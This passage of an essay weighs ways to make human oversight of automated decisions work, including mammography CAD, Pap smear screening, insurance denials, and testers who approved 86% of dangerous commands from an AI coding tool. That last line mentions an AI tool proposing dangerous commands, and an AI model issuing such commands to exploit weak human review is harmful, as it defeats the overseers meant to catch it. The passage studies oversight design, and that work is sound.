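The evidence is weakest for requiring a person to be present. Cigna's doctors were present, and so were the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands from an AI coding tool. A person who is present can at least overrule the machine, as human reviewers in Texas often did in the WISeR program.

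Processes work better when people cannot skip them. Early CAD relied on radiologists to follow instructions to read the images before looking at its marks, and some British readers ignored them. In the German PRAIM study, the software enforced this order by delaying its warnings until the radiologist had read the images, and those warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. PRAIM's software was also much more accurate than early CAD, so the enforced order was not the only reason for this result.

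Some evidence from Pap smear reading supports workload limits. Accuracy fell when screeners read more than 100 slides a day with a machine's help. But these limits address haste, which was not the main problem with CAD. A limit of 100 mammograms a day would not have affected a clinic that screened 80 women a day, and its radiologists could still have relied too much on the absence of a CAD mark.

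Measuring errors has the strongest support, but most of the evidence is indirect. The MASAI trial could show that reduced reading was acceptably safe because it counted interval cancers, and planted test cases can reveal lapses that ordinary results don't show. Skitka and colleagues' experiment suggests that people take more care when they must answer for their accuracy. Nobody has compared similar clinics or insurers with and without a legal duty to measure the errors that reviewers catch.

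Insurance would be the cheapest place to try it. A regulator could have independent doctors re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen denials. At five minutes each, this would take about 83 hours and cost roughly $21,000 at $250 an hour. If 10% of the denials were wrong, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. The regulator also would not have to wait years for a cancer to appear. Doctors often disagree about what care is necessary, so two should judge each case without seeing the insurer's decision.
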